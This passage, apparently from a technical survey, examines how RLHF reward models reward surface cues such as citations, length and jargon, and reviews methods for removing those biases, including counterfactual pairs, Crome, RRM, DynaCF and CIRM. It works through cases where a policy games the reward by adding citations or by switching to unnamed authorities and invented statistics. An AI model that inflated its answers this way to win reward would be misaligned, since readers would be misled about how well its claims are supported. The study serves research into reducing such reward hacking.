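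In a final run, "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog" combined 500 rewritten pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the three cues that had responded well on their own. It left out lists and sycophancy. The skew rate fell from about 61% to 45.2% for length, just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness. Miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively, and RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. The results for length and jargon were nearly as good as in the separate runs, with fewer pairs for each cue. A developer could probably correct for citations and several other cues together.

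### Matching the length and changing the content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) used a different design to address length alone in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. They wanted to train on comparisons between responses of about the same length, so that only the content could explain the preference.

Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A at B's length while keeping its meaning. If the reward model now prefers B, its original choice apparently depended on length. Kim and colleagues made several such variants of each answer and flagged a pair as biased when more than half of the variants reversed the choice. This happened in 47% of nearly 50,000 pairs.

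The researchers made two kinds of training example from the flagged pairs. In the first, B is preferred to the shortened A. In the second, A is preferred to a version of itself with the same length but different content. After removing duplicates, they had about 412,000 examples, several hundred times as many as Bharadwaj and colleagues used for any one cue.

Some of the labels are questionable. The preference for B over the shortened A comes from a reward model's scores, not from a person. The content changes include swapping one fact for another and replacing a metaphor with a literal statement, neither of which necessarily makes an answer worse. "Same length" is also a loose condition, because answers of 210 and 370 tokens fall into the same bin. A classifier checked whether the edits kept or changed the meaning as intended, but it passed about 99% of them, so it may have been lenient.

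Kim and colleagues tested the original and retrained reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original model agreed with people in 24.9% of pairs, and the retrained model in 49.3%. That is a large reduction in length bias, but choosing at random would score 50%. On the first version of RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, again close to chance, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. It is hard to tell from these figures alone whether the retrained model judges content without regard to length or has become worse at judging answers in general.

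The policy results are more encouraging. Kim and colleagues trained policies with the original and retrained reward models, then compared their answers with those of Llama 2 7B Chat. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose from 19.0% with the original reward model to 37.2% with the retrained one. The policy trained with the retrained model wrote answers that were 45% shorter on average, but its unadjusted win rate was still higher, at 32.6% compared with 28.5%. A policy trained with ODIN, an earlier method for reducing length bias, wrote equally short answers but won only about 12% of its comparisons, so shorter answers alone can't explain the improvement. The retrained reward model must have rewarded something useful that the benchmarks didn't capture.

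LoRA takes less compute than full training because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It failed here, leaving agreement on the shorter answers at 24.8%. Bharadwaj and colleagues got better results with LoRA, so the method can work, but a developer should check that the bias has actually changed.

### Citation versions of the two designs

Neither study trained on citations, so the designs below are proposals. To adapt the method of Bharadwaj and colleagues, a developer would collect preference pairs without citations, then have a program insert a citation into each rejected response. For example, the plain Bush answer would be the chosen response, and the Clinton answer with an added Britannica citation would be the rejected one. About 750 such pairs and 250 ordinary pairs, some of which contain natural citations, would match the scale of the jargon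 run.

The developer would put the reference on the better answer in half of the pairs, as in the earlier content pairs, to keep the reward model from treating citations as a sign of error. The developer would also need to check the token limit, because the original study cut training examples off at 512 tokens, which could remove a reference list at the end of a long answer.

In the earlier example, the cited Clinton answer scored 0.6 and the plain Bush answer 0.4. Removing the citation lowers the Clinton answer's score to −0.2, which reverses the choice, so a version of Kim and colleagues' design would flag the pair as biased. It would then train the reward model to prefer the plain Bush answer to the plain Clinton answer, and the cited Bush answer to the cited Clinton answer.

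However, both responses have a citation in one example and neither has one in the other. If the score is a content part plus a citation bonus, the bonus cancels out in both examples, so training on them doesn't directly change it. Training could widen the content gap between the Bush and Clinton answers from 0.6 to more than 0.8, so that a citation no longer outweighs the error, but adding a citation to a correct answer would still raise the policy's score by 0.8.

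The same objection applies to length, yet length bias did fall. One likely reason is that the training data consisted entirely of matched examples, so nothing encouraged the model to use length and an existing preference could fade. Matched examples would probably have less effect if the developer mixed them with many ordinary votes that favour citations. Tied citation pairs are a useful addition because they act directly on the citation bonus.

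### How far jargon can stand in for citations

Of the five cues, jargon is the most similar to citations. Both can make an answer look more expert without making it more useful. Both also seem to have a modest advantage in ordinary votes, 54.4% for jargon in the Skywork sample and about 55% for a typical difference in the number of citations on the public search site. The two figures come from different kinds of analysis, but they suggest that training on a thousand pairs could correct a bias of this size.

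Citations differ from these five cues mainly because a citation makes a claim that someone can check. If training overshoots and the policy avoids citations, its answers will be harder to verify, whereas avoiding jargon will make its writing plainer.

Reversed labels also had better support for jargon, because raters had read both versions and preferred the plainer one in 79% of pairs. Comparable votes on citations would need raters who open the sources, but the participants in this study had three or four minutes per submission, including time to write a justification. Without source checks, their votes would mostly measure how much they like seeing citations. Matching the human skew rate would then preserve the bias the training was supposed to remove.

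Reward models may also differ in the direction of the bias, as the raters and judges did. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report in *From Lists to Emojis* that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models strongly favour certain kinds of formatting, including links. But a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders*, which looks for interpretable features inside a preference model, discusses a feature that penalized web addresses. The commenter objected that language models can recall many useful addresses, so penalizing all of them poorly reflects what people want.

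## Causal augmentation: Crome and related methods

Bharadwaj and colleagues picked five cues in advance and made separate training pairs for each. Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, whose tie loss appeared earlier, targets cues that nobody has identified. It edits an answer's quality rather than its style, then adds tied pairs in which quality can't matter because neither answer addresses the question. This made reward models more accurate on two benchmarks. Unlike citation pairs, however, Crome doesn't directly teach a reward model that a citation adds nothing to a relevant answer.

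### Quality, citations and votes

Crome's causal model divides an answer's features into two groups. Causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance, determine how good the answer is for a given question. Spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, often occur together with the causal ones but don't affect the answer's quality. The true reward is R* = f(Q, C), where Q is the question and C stands for the causal attributes. Given Q and C, the spurious attributes provide no further information about R*.

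Srivastava and colleagues assume that causal attributes would still be linked to reward if other people wrote and rated the answers, whereas the links between spurious attributes and reward might weaken or reverse. The number of citations looks spurious by this test, since voters on the public search site tended to favour answers with more citations and the researchers in SciArena tended to favour answers with fewer, although the two groups judged different answers.

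Cited answers may win votes because they are more accurate or because raters like citations, but Crome's model allows only for accuracy. In the conference version of the paper, Srivastava and colleagues describe R* as either the human label or the ground truth, and assume that it depends only on the question and the causal attributes. But if raters shown two answers that differ only in their citations choose the cited one 65% of the time, the label also depends on the citations. Because both quality and citations can affect votes, a developer applying the model to citations has to treat quality and votes as separate variables and make the reward depend only on quality.

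### When an edit shows the effect of a citation

When a developer adds a citation to an answer, the difference in score between the two copies is the effect of that edit. Whether it is also the effect of citations in general depends on four assumptions:

- The edit changes nothing else that affects the score, or double rewriting cancels the other changes.
- The citation adds no facts of its own.
- The inserted citation resembles the ones a policy would write.
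- The edited answers resemble the answers that the reward model will later score.

To measure the effect on raters, the developer would have to show people the two copies and collect new votes.

None of these assumptions implies that the effect should be zero. The developer makes that judgement by choosing a tie label.

### How Crome makes its pairs

Srivastava and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 preference pairs, and used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the new answers.

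Given a question and its two answers, Gemini first lists five attributes that should determine answer quality. When the prompt requested a table of two possible causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

It then rewrites each answer five times, changing one attribute each time to make the preferred answer worse or the rejected answer better. In the global warming example, the preferred answer explains that greenhouse gases trap heat, and the less accurate version claims that they "make the sky brighter". It labels the preferred answer as better than each of its degraded versions, and each upgraded version as better than the original rejected answer. These ten new pairs teach the reward model to respond to quality. The edits sometimes change more than one attribute. For example, the version with reduced clarity leaves out the sentence about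 trapping heat, so it is also less complete.

The tied pairs are made by placing two answers under an unrelated question. In one example, both answers discuss the themes of *The Chances*, a comedy from 1621, but the new question is about RS232 and RS485, two standards for connecting devices. Neither answer helps with that question, so the pair is labeled a tie, no matter how much the answers differ in style or in accuracy about the play.

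Finally, an ordinary reward model trained on the original pairs predicts the label of every new pair. Crome keeps only the pairs on which the prediction is off by more than 0.2. A tied pair therefore stays in the data only if the ordinary model gives one answer a probability above 70%. The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original.

Crome depends on a language model to identify quality attributes, although it doesn't need a list of surface cues. For the global warming question, Gemini listed format as a quality attribute, even though formatting is a standard example of a spurious one. It also listed references to unavailable sources as a flaw, because the rejected answer included "See Table 1" but no such table. For a medical question, a language model might well list "cites evidence" as an attribute. Crome would then add citations to rejected answers and label the cited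 copies as better, strengthening the citation bonus the developer wanted to remove. Developers using Crome against a citation bias can check for this problem by first searching the attribute lists for citations.

### Benchmark results

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with *RRM* (2024), an earlier method that also adds training pairs. They tested standard reward models, which give each answer a score, and models that read both answers together and pick the better one.

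Besides RewardBench, they used reWordBench, which alters RewardBench examples in ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding typos or quotation marks. The reWordBench data was not public, so they rebuilt it from the published description. The table gives accuracy in percent for models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Scoring model: RewardBench | Scoring model: reWordBench | Choosing model: RewardBench | Choosing model: reWordBench |
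|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1 | 61.5 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 65.7 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 69.8 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

The paper's headline gains over RRM, of up to 5.3 points on average, 12.4 on safety and 7.1 on reasoning, come from the choosing model. Developers need a scoring model for RLHF, and the scoring model's average gain over RRM was 2.0 points. Its safety accuracy rose by 10.9 points and reasoning by 1.4, but accuracy on difficult chat questions fell by 3.3.

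On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the reward model trained with Crome was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 74.6% for ordinary training. A small drop would be expected if the model had stopped using cues that help predict that dataset's preference labels, but it could also mean the added pairs taught it some wrong preferences.

One of the reWordBench edits appends a random web address or Twitter handle. This is the closest these tests come to citations, but the resemblance is weak because a random address isn't presented as evidence for anything. The average over all the edits doesn't measure how a model would react to a reference to a plausible source.

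Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to select the best of 32 candidate answers. GPT-4 preferred Crome's selection in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, and the rest were ties. GPT-4's judgments may also depend on surface features, so this result is weaker evidence of robustness than the comparisons with fixed labels.

### Which ties worked best

Crome's main version uses only irrelevant questions to create ties, but Srivastava and colleagues also tried other methods. In one variant, a language model paraphrased an answer, and the two versions received a tie label. In another, the language model rewrote the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content but kept the rejected answer's style. They also trained a version with no ties and one that combined irrelevant questions with matched content.

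Every version with ties did better than the one without. Irrelevant questions gave the highest average on RewardBench, and matched content gave the highest on reWordBench, which tests surface changes.

The matched-content design is the closest of these to a citation pair, since both answers address the question and differ mainly in presentation. But Srivastava and colleagues prefer the design that uses irrelevant questions. They found that the rewritten content didn't match perfectly, so some of the tie labels were wrong. They also point out that matched-content pairs can't cover surface features that change whenever quality does.

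Most citation edits leave the prose unchanged, so imperfect matching is much less of a problem for citations. By analogy, then, the good result on reWordBench is stronger evidence for citation pairs than the authors' preference for irrelevant questions is against them.

### Why the citation bonus can survive

Srivastava and colleagues prove a theorem which might seem to guarantee that Crome removes any citation bonus. In an idealised setting, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of causal attributes and only logarithmically on the number of spurious ones. But the proof assumes that improving or degrading an answer leaves all its spurious features unchanged. (Crome's tied pairs exist partly because this isn't true of real rewrites.)

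If a language model degrades the cited Bush answer by changing the name to Bill Clinton and leaves the citation alone, both answers carry the same citation. The citation bonus then cancels out, as in the citation version of Kim and colleagues' design, so a bonus of zero and a bonus of 0.8 fit the pair equally well. The theorem still gives zero because its estimator picks the solution with the smallest coefficients among all those that fit. There is no reason to expect the same result from a neural network trained partly on votes that favour citations.

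The ties under irrelevant questions do train the reward model to ignore citations, but only for irrelevant answers, not for the relevant answers where this is needed. For example, when the plain and cited Bush answers are both paired with the question "How does photosynthesis work?", the tie label teaches the model that adding a citation doesn't make an irrelevant answer better.

Let u be the citation bonus on irrelevant answers and w the bonus on relevant ones. Setting u = 0 fits the ties, and setting w = 0.62 fits the raters' 65% preference for cited answers, which comes from relevant answers. A network can distinguish relevant answers from irrelevant ones, so it can fit both, and adding more ties of this kind doesn't change the best value of w. By contrast, n tied citation pairs under the original question would lower w to 0.30, as calculated earlier.

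Srivastava and colleagues describe the effect on formatting in the same way. They write that if a reward model has learned to reward bullet points, the ties teach it to reward them only when the content is relevant. For citations, this would protect against a policy that ignores the question and lists references, but not against one that answers correctly and adds a reference for the extra 0.62.

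Some of the effect probably carries over to relevant answers. A network may learn one shared adjustment if that is easier than learning separate bonuses for relevant and irrelevant answers. Adding the ties also improved accuracy on reWordBench, where the answers are mostly relevant. Nobody appears to have measured how much of a citation bonus Crome removes.

A developer could find out by training one model with Crome and another with Crome plus citation pairs, then comparing their citation bonuses on relevant answers. The developer would need to change the filter first. At a gap of 0.8, the ordinary model gives the cited Bush answer a probability of 0.69, only 0.19 above the tie value of 0.5, and Crome would discard the pair as too easy. A pair passes the filter only if its gap exceeds about 0.85, so a moderate bonus on every answer could go uncorrected.

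### RRM and answers to other prompts

RRM is simpler than Crome because it needs no rewriting. It adds pairs that contain an answer to the prompt and an answer taken from some other prompt, and labels the answer to the prompt as preferred. *RRM* describes the aim as separating contextual signals from context-free artifacts. The presence of a citation is context-free because a model can detect it without reading the question.

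For example, the plain Bush answer might be paired with an explanation of photosynthesis with three references. A reward model that relied heavily on citations would get this pair wrong, and training would correct the error. But such errors are rare once the model has learned to recognize relevance, because an explanation of photosynthesis is obviously irrelevant to a question about a president.

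In the earlier calculation, content pairs with such an obvious difference lowered the citation weight only from 0.62 to 0.57. RRM, like Crome's ties, therefore teaches the reward model that a citation doesn't make up for irrelevance, but it teaches little about how to compare two relevant answers that differ in their references.

RRM still did well as a general method. In Crome's tests of scoring models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT, it raised accuracy on difficult chat questions from 58.9% to 69.2%, more than Crome did, without using any rewritten answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which trains reward models on examples designed to fool them, also reports that RRM's approach is effective. *RRM* suggests matching artifacts between the two responses as future work. If the citations matched, the bonus for them would cancel out, as it does in Crome's quality pairs.

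### Methods that need to know the cue

Not having to name the cue helps when a developer doesn't know what a reward model has learned. It matters less for citations, which are easy to name and count. Three other methods use knowledge of the cue without adding counterfactual pairs to the training data. One is DynaCF, the method from Liu and colleagues whose rules for rejecting faulty edits appeared earlier. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) introduces PRISM, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM.

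| Method | What the developer must supply | What the method changes |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | Answers to other prompts | Training pairs |
| Crome | A language model that lists and edits quality attributes | Training pairs |
| Citation pairs | Clean ways to edit citations | Training pairs |
| DynaCF | Rules that edit out the cue | Weights of existing pairs |
| PRISM | A measure of the cue for every training response | Training loss |
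| CIRM | A measure of the cue for a few hundred responses | Neurons in the finished model |

**DynaCF** edits the preferred response in each training pair and measures how much its score lead over the rejected response changes. If the lead changes a lot, the pair gets less weight in the next training step. Suppose the cited Bush answer leads a plain answer by 0.8, and the lead disappears when a rule deletes the citation. With the published settings, the pair's weight falls from 1 to 0.2. The method repeats this check throughout training because the model's scoring changes as it learns.

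On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the less attractive style, DynaCF raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Qwen3-4B from 41.3% to 50.0%, the same score as guessing. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy fell to 38.5%.

DynaCF would need care with citations because it edits only preferred responses. In the example with a 65% preference for cited answers, deleting citations would reduce the weight of pairs in which the cited answer won and leave the others at full weight. The citation bonus would then be about 0.28 instead of 0.62. But if raters chose the cited answer only 45% of the time, the same procedure would enlarge the existing penalty on citations, because it would still reduce the weight of the cited answer's wins. Liu and colleagues name the restriction to preferred responses as a limitation and suggest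 testing both preferred and rejected responses.

**PRISM** adds a penalty to the loss when the scores in a training batch correlate with a measured cue. It also trains for a slightly larger score gap when two responses have similar amounts of the cue. Ye and colleagues measured length by counting characters and had GPT-4o rate sycophancy from 0 to 10. Counting the citations in each response would be enough to measure that cue.

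On RM-Bench, their trained model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. But scores can be uncorrelated with a feature even when the model isn't invariant to it. If the cited answers in a batch have better content, worth 0.5 points on average, the only way to make cited and uncited answers score the same on average is to subtract 0.5 for having a citation. A reward model could then pass the correlation test while penalizing the cited copy in every citation pair. The features should also be chosen carefully. Ye and colleagues included helpfulness among theirs, which a reward model shouldn't ignore.

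**CIRM** changes a reward model after it has been trained. Shinoda and colleagues used 500 examples to find neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five cues: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. When the model scores a new response, CIRM sets those neurons, less than 2% of the total, to their median values, as if every response had a typical amount of the cue.

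The causal idea is to hold the cue's neurons fixed, so that any remaining difference between two scores has to come from the rest of the network. Statisticians call this remaining difference a controlled direct effect. In the Bush example, the cited and plain copies would get the same values in the neurons associated with citations, and their scores would move closer together if those neurons carried the bonus.

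Shinoda and colleagues used a two-billion-parameter reward model to label training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CIRM raised the resulting policy's length-adjusted win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 from 37.5% to 41.9%. A reward model with 70 billion parameters gave 40.6%. Results on direct tests of robustness were less consistent. Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for the small model but fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for a larger one.

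CIRM finds its neurons by correlation, which is a particular problem for citations. A neuron that is active when an answer has references may also respond to scientific vocabulary or careful reasoning, and fixing its activity at a set value would remove that information too. Citation pairs could help a developer find neurons whose activity changes when only the citation changes. Shinoda and colleagues did not test this proposal.

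## How training on chosen perturbations can fail

A reward model that handles its training pairs correctly can still misjudge citations in other responses. The edited pairs may leave out some of the ways a policy can cite a source, or training may overcorrect and make the model penalize good citations. The model may also stop rewarding citations but start rewarding something else that makes an answer look well researched, such as a precise statistic. The evidence for these failures comes from other tasks and features, so it applies only partly to citation pairs.

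### Edits that cover too little

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) studies a task in which a language model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It implies the second sentence, "The two children near the lady are eating something." If "eating" in the second sentence is changed to "drinking", the first sentence contradicts it. Training on small edits like this is supposed to teach the model which words matter.

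But changing "two" to "three" would also produce a contradiction. If every edit in the training data changes a verb, the number of children stays the same while the label changes, so the number seems unrelated to the label. The model can then learn to rely only on verbs. On sentences with a changed number, it may do worse than a model trained without edited examples.

Joshi and He analyse this in a simple model that predicts a label y, either 1 or −1, by least squares. Both relevant and spurious features vary with the label in the training data, but only the relevant ones do in the test data. The proposition assumes that, for a given label, every feature has variance 1 and the relevant and spurious features have means yμᵣ and yμₛ, where μᵣ and μₛ are vectors of length 1. Let a be the share of μᵣ's squared length that comes from the edited features, so that a = 1 means the edits cover everything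 relevant.

The error is the average squared difference from the predictions of an ideal model, which uses all the relevant features and no spurious ones. Without edited data, the error is 1/6, because the model relies partly on spurious features. Edited data removes that reliance, but it also removes the weight on every relevant feature that the edits leave alone. The error is then

error with incomplete edits = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)),

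which is greater than 1/6 whenever a is below 0.5. If the edits cover a quarter of the relevant signal, the error is 0.3, nearly twice as high as without any edits. (The published proposition puts the limit at about 0.767, but its proof omits the correlation between edited and unedited features, which exists because both depend on the label. The formula above includes it.)

In the main experiment, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on 1,400 examples, half of them originals and half copies that crowd workers had edited in one particular way. They trained the comparison model on 1,400 unedited examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

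| Type of edit in the test | No edits in training | Only insertions | Only word replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 74.9 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Word replacements | 75.2 | 67.8 | 79.7 |
| Changed quantities | 74.4 | 66.3 | 69.9 |
| Negation | 69.3 | 55.0 | 66.0 |
| Deletions | 65.8 | 69.8 | 61.8 |

Both models trained on edited data did best on their own type of edit and worse than the comparison model on most of the others. But in a second task, answering yes/no questions about a passage, training on word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit. Accuracy on a different dataset also rose when Joshi and He mixed in more types of edit while keeping the number of examples at 1,400.

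The proportion of edited examples seems to matter too. When only 10% of 7,000 examples were edited copies, the models did about as well as the comparison model on most unfamiliar edits. Joshi and He suggest that the ordinary examples keep the model from overfitting to one type of edit. A developer would normally mix citation pairs with many ordinary preference pairs, so this version is closer to how citation training would be done.

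### What carries over to tied pairs

Joshi and He's edits change the correct label, whereas the two copies in a tied citation pair are equally good. They note that label-changing edits help a model that reacts too little to relevant changes, while label-preserving edits help one that reacts too much to irrelevant changes. Citation ties are meant to correct this overreaction.

The harm in their analysis also depends on the model labelling one example at a time. An unedited feature then appears with both labels and loses its weight. A reward model instead trains on the difference between two scores. Both copies of the Bush answer name Bush, so if the score is a sum of separate parts, his name cancels out and the pair doesn't teach the model to give less weight to who was president. A real network's score doesn't separate so neatly, but the proposition doesn't imply that training on a narrow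 set of citation ties is worse than training on none.

The experiment's other lesson, that training on one kind of edit may not help with another, does seem relevant. Suppose a policy starts by putting a bracketed reference in 15% of its answers, naming a source in the sentence in 5%, and citing nothing in the rest. The reward model adds 0.62 for either kind of citation, and β is 3, as in the earlier examples. If the citation pairs contain only bracketed references and remove only that bonus, the trained policy changes as follows:

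| Kind of answer | Starting policy | Both bonuses | Bonus for named sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracketed reference | 15% | 46% | 12% |
| Source named in the sentence | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| No citation | 80% | 38% | 63% |

Citations become less common overall, but "According to Encyclopaedia Britannica" becomes more common than if the developer had done nothing.

Edits can also strengthen a shortcut that the training data already contains. In the original sentence pairs, words such as "not" were more common in contradictions, and crowd workers' edits widened the gap. On pairs that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% without it. The equivalent for citations would be a dataset in which the rejected answer usually has the reference.

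### A penalty on every citation

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) deliberately built a dataset that is unbalanced in this way. From the mistakes of LLM judges, they identified six biases, including "concreteness bias", a tendency to trust answers with specific details such as cited authorities, numbers and complex terms. To counter these biases, they made 8,504 pairs in which the rejected answer has a serious error but would still appeal to a judge. GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected answers.

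Park and colleagues warn that such a collection of counterexamples naturally introduces the opposite bias. They write that "Mitigating biases by introducing new biases might be an unstable solution" and recommend using their data only alongside other preference data.

Park and colleagues followed this advice when they retrained a reward model, and they also merged the new weights with the original ones. On RewardBench, accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 65.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. On their own test of the six biases, the model chose correctly in 14 of 17 length pairs, up from 7. But in pairs where the wrong answer gives a familiar saying or fact instead of following the instruction, it chose correctly in only 7 of 12, down from 11. They suggest that their data may not cover every bias.

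These results don't show whether the retrained model learned the opposite biases. In each pair of the bias test, the wrong answer has the appealing feature, so a model that penalized the feature everywhere would get a perfect score. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results are better evidence that over-correction happens, because training pushed reward models further from the raters' preferences on lists and sycophancy.

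An over-corrected reward model would lower an answer's score for including a reference, however good the source. Suppose the penalty is 0.73, as in the earlier example with too many reversed labels. The Bush answer would score 0.4 without a reference but −0.33 with its Britannica reference, which is below the plain Clinton answer's −0.2. A system choosing between the referenced Bush answer and the plain Clinton answer would return the wrong president. A policy trained on these scores would also learn to leave out references on medical or legal questions, where readers most need them.

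Reversed labels and unbalanced content pairs could both cause this, but tied pairs are unlikely to do so by themselves.

### When optimisation moves to another feature

Even a correction of the right size can change how a policy uses other features. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for corrections that shift optimisation pressure onto another spurious feature without improving the answers. They classify a correction by comparing a policy trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward.

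| Quality of the answers | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No real effect | Substitution |
| Gets worse | Over-correction | Harmful substitution |

The definition counts any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease. In the idealised policy from the first section, removing a small bonus w from one feature changes the average amount of another by about −β × w × (their covariance in the policy's answers). The second feature becomes more common if the two tend to replace each other, as bracketed references and named sources do, and less common if they usually appear together. Only an increase would suggest that the policy is raising its score in a new way.

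In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with scores from a Skywork reward model, minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
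| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty had no effect on confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes in both.

It is less clear how the length penalty made the policy more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy expressed more confidence because reward models tend to favour it. But a shorter answer also has less room for caveats or for working something out, so the penalty might have had the same effects even if the reward model had not rewarded confidence. The penalty may also have been too large, because its size was fixed in advance rather than matched to the reward model's measured preference for length. Whatever the explanation, the developer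 would have shorter answers and a much less accurate policy.

A correlation between features may not be enough to predict substitution. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, a length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy, even though this correlation might suggest that it would increase it. The two studies measured sycophancy differently, which may explain the difference.

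### Why a fixed test set can miss it

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish success from substitution or over-correction. In their example, only the starting policy changes, while the reward model, the correction and the test answers stay the same. Every test on the fixed answers gives the same result, but the correction leads to success, contaminated success, harmful substitution or over-correction, depending on which features occur together in the starting policy's own answers.

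They found a related problem when they re-tested a published method for removing length bias from a finished reward model's scores. Over a whole collection of answers, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three of these four had a stronger correlation with length than before the correction. Using the corrected scores to select answers to maths problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points in one case.

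Citation pairs should be less prone to this problem, because both copies in a pair always answer the same prompt. Training on them can still fail to prevent substitution, because the pairs don't show what the policy will start to write instead of citations.

The proposed remedy checks corrections for substitution but does not prevent it. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two starting policies. The developer then measures the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none reported with enough of this information to rule out substitution. Even a good result would cover only the features the developer measured.

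They also advise reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction. If training halved every score, the reward model would rank answers as before, but the KL penalty would have twice as much influence on the policy. In the earlier example, this alone would lower the policy's citation rate from 62% to 39%, and a developer could mistake the drop for a weaker preference for citations.

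### What could replace a citation

None of these studies measured what a policy does when citations stop earning a bonus. The substitutes suggested here are inferred from the impression a citation gives that someone has checked the answer. Concreteness bias, which groups cited authorities with numbers and technical terms, gives them some support, but Park and colleagues did not test these features separately or examine whether one replaces another.

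| Possible substitute | Example | Difficulty with using a tied pair |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed authority | "Researchers at a leading university found that George W. Bush was the president in 2006." | Deleting the phrase can make a claim sound more certain |
| Quotation | "As one historian put it, 'Bush was firmly in charge that year.'" | A genuine quotation can be evidence |
| Precise statistic | "George W. Bush, who served for 2,922 days, was the president in 2006." | A correct figure adds information |

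Some of these replacements would be worse for readers than the original citations. A reader can search for an invented book and find that it doesn't exist, but can't look up "researchers at a leading university."

Training on citation ties could even create a preference for such phrases. Suppose that in half of the n rated pairs from the 65% example, the cited answer also says "researchers found", but the raters don't care about the phrase. Training on the votes alone would give the citation a weight of 0.62 and the phrase a weight of zero.

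Now the developer adds citation pairs that are labeled as ties and don't contain the phrase. These pairs lower the reward model's weight on citations, but the model can still fit the votes on answers with the phrase by increasing the phrase's weight to make up the difference.

| Ties added | Citation weight | Phrase weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0 |
| n | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 3n | 0.09 | 0.53 |

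An answer with both features still gets a bonus of 0.62, but a policy can now get most of it without citing anything. With 3n ties and β = 3, training would multiply the odds that an uncited answer contains the phrase by about five.

The example probably exaggerates the problem. Ordinary preference data would also include answers with the phrase but no citation, and if raters were indifferent to the phrase, their votes on those answers would keep its weight down. A developer could also add tied pairs that differ only in the phrase, as long as deleting it leaves the claim equally accurate. This wouldn't work for statistics, because a correct figure is useful. A separate component with access to sources would have to catch invented statistics, as with false citations.

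## Testing on citation changes the model was not trained on

A reward model that scores both copies in its training pairs equally may have learned to ignore only those edits. To find out whether it ignores citations more generally, a developer has to test it on changes absent from the training pairs, and then check which answers it scores highly when a policy optimises against it. Nobody appears to have published such a test for citations. The protocol here is a proposal, though many of its parts come from published work on other cues.

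### Holding out whole families of edits

Training on pairs made by adding citations and testing on pairs made by removing them provides only weak evidence. Both kinds of pair compare a cited text with an uncited one, and the reward model's input doesn't include which copy came first. If a program inserts and deletes the citations cleanly, the two kinds of pair hardly differ.

The test is still useful for detecting whether the reward model reacts to traces of editing. If the score difference is c + t for additions and c − t for removals, as in the earlier calculation, comparing the two reveals that reaction. The test also compares citations that someone inserted with citations that a language model wrote on its own. But the developer learns nothing from it about changes in which both copies have citations.

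It makes more sense to treat adding and removing citations as one family of edits, changes in presence, and to hold out other families completely. One is changes of source, which includes swapping and falsifying citations. Another is changes of number, such as going from one citation to five. A reward model could score zero citations and one citation equally and still give extra credit for five, and a policy can add the fifth as easily as the first. A third is changes of form, where the citation style changes but the source doesn't.

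The developer should write down the expected result before testing, because it depends on the labels used in training. If the pairs for all four operators were labeled as ties, replacing a supporting source with an irrelevant one should leave the score unchanged. If the developer trained the model to penalize irrelevant sources, the score should fall.

The test also needs comparison models. One is the original reward model. Another is a copy trained on the same number of ordinary preference pairs, since any further training can change the scores. The last is a copy whose training pairs include the held-out family, which shows how much of the bonus training can remove. The developer can then calculate

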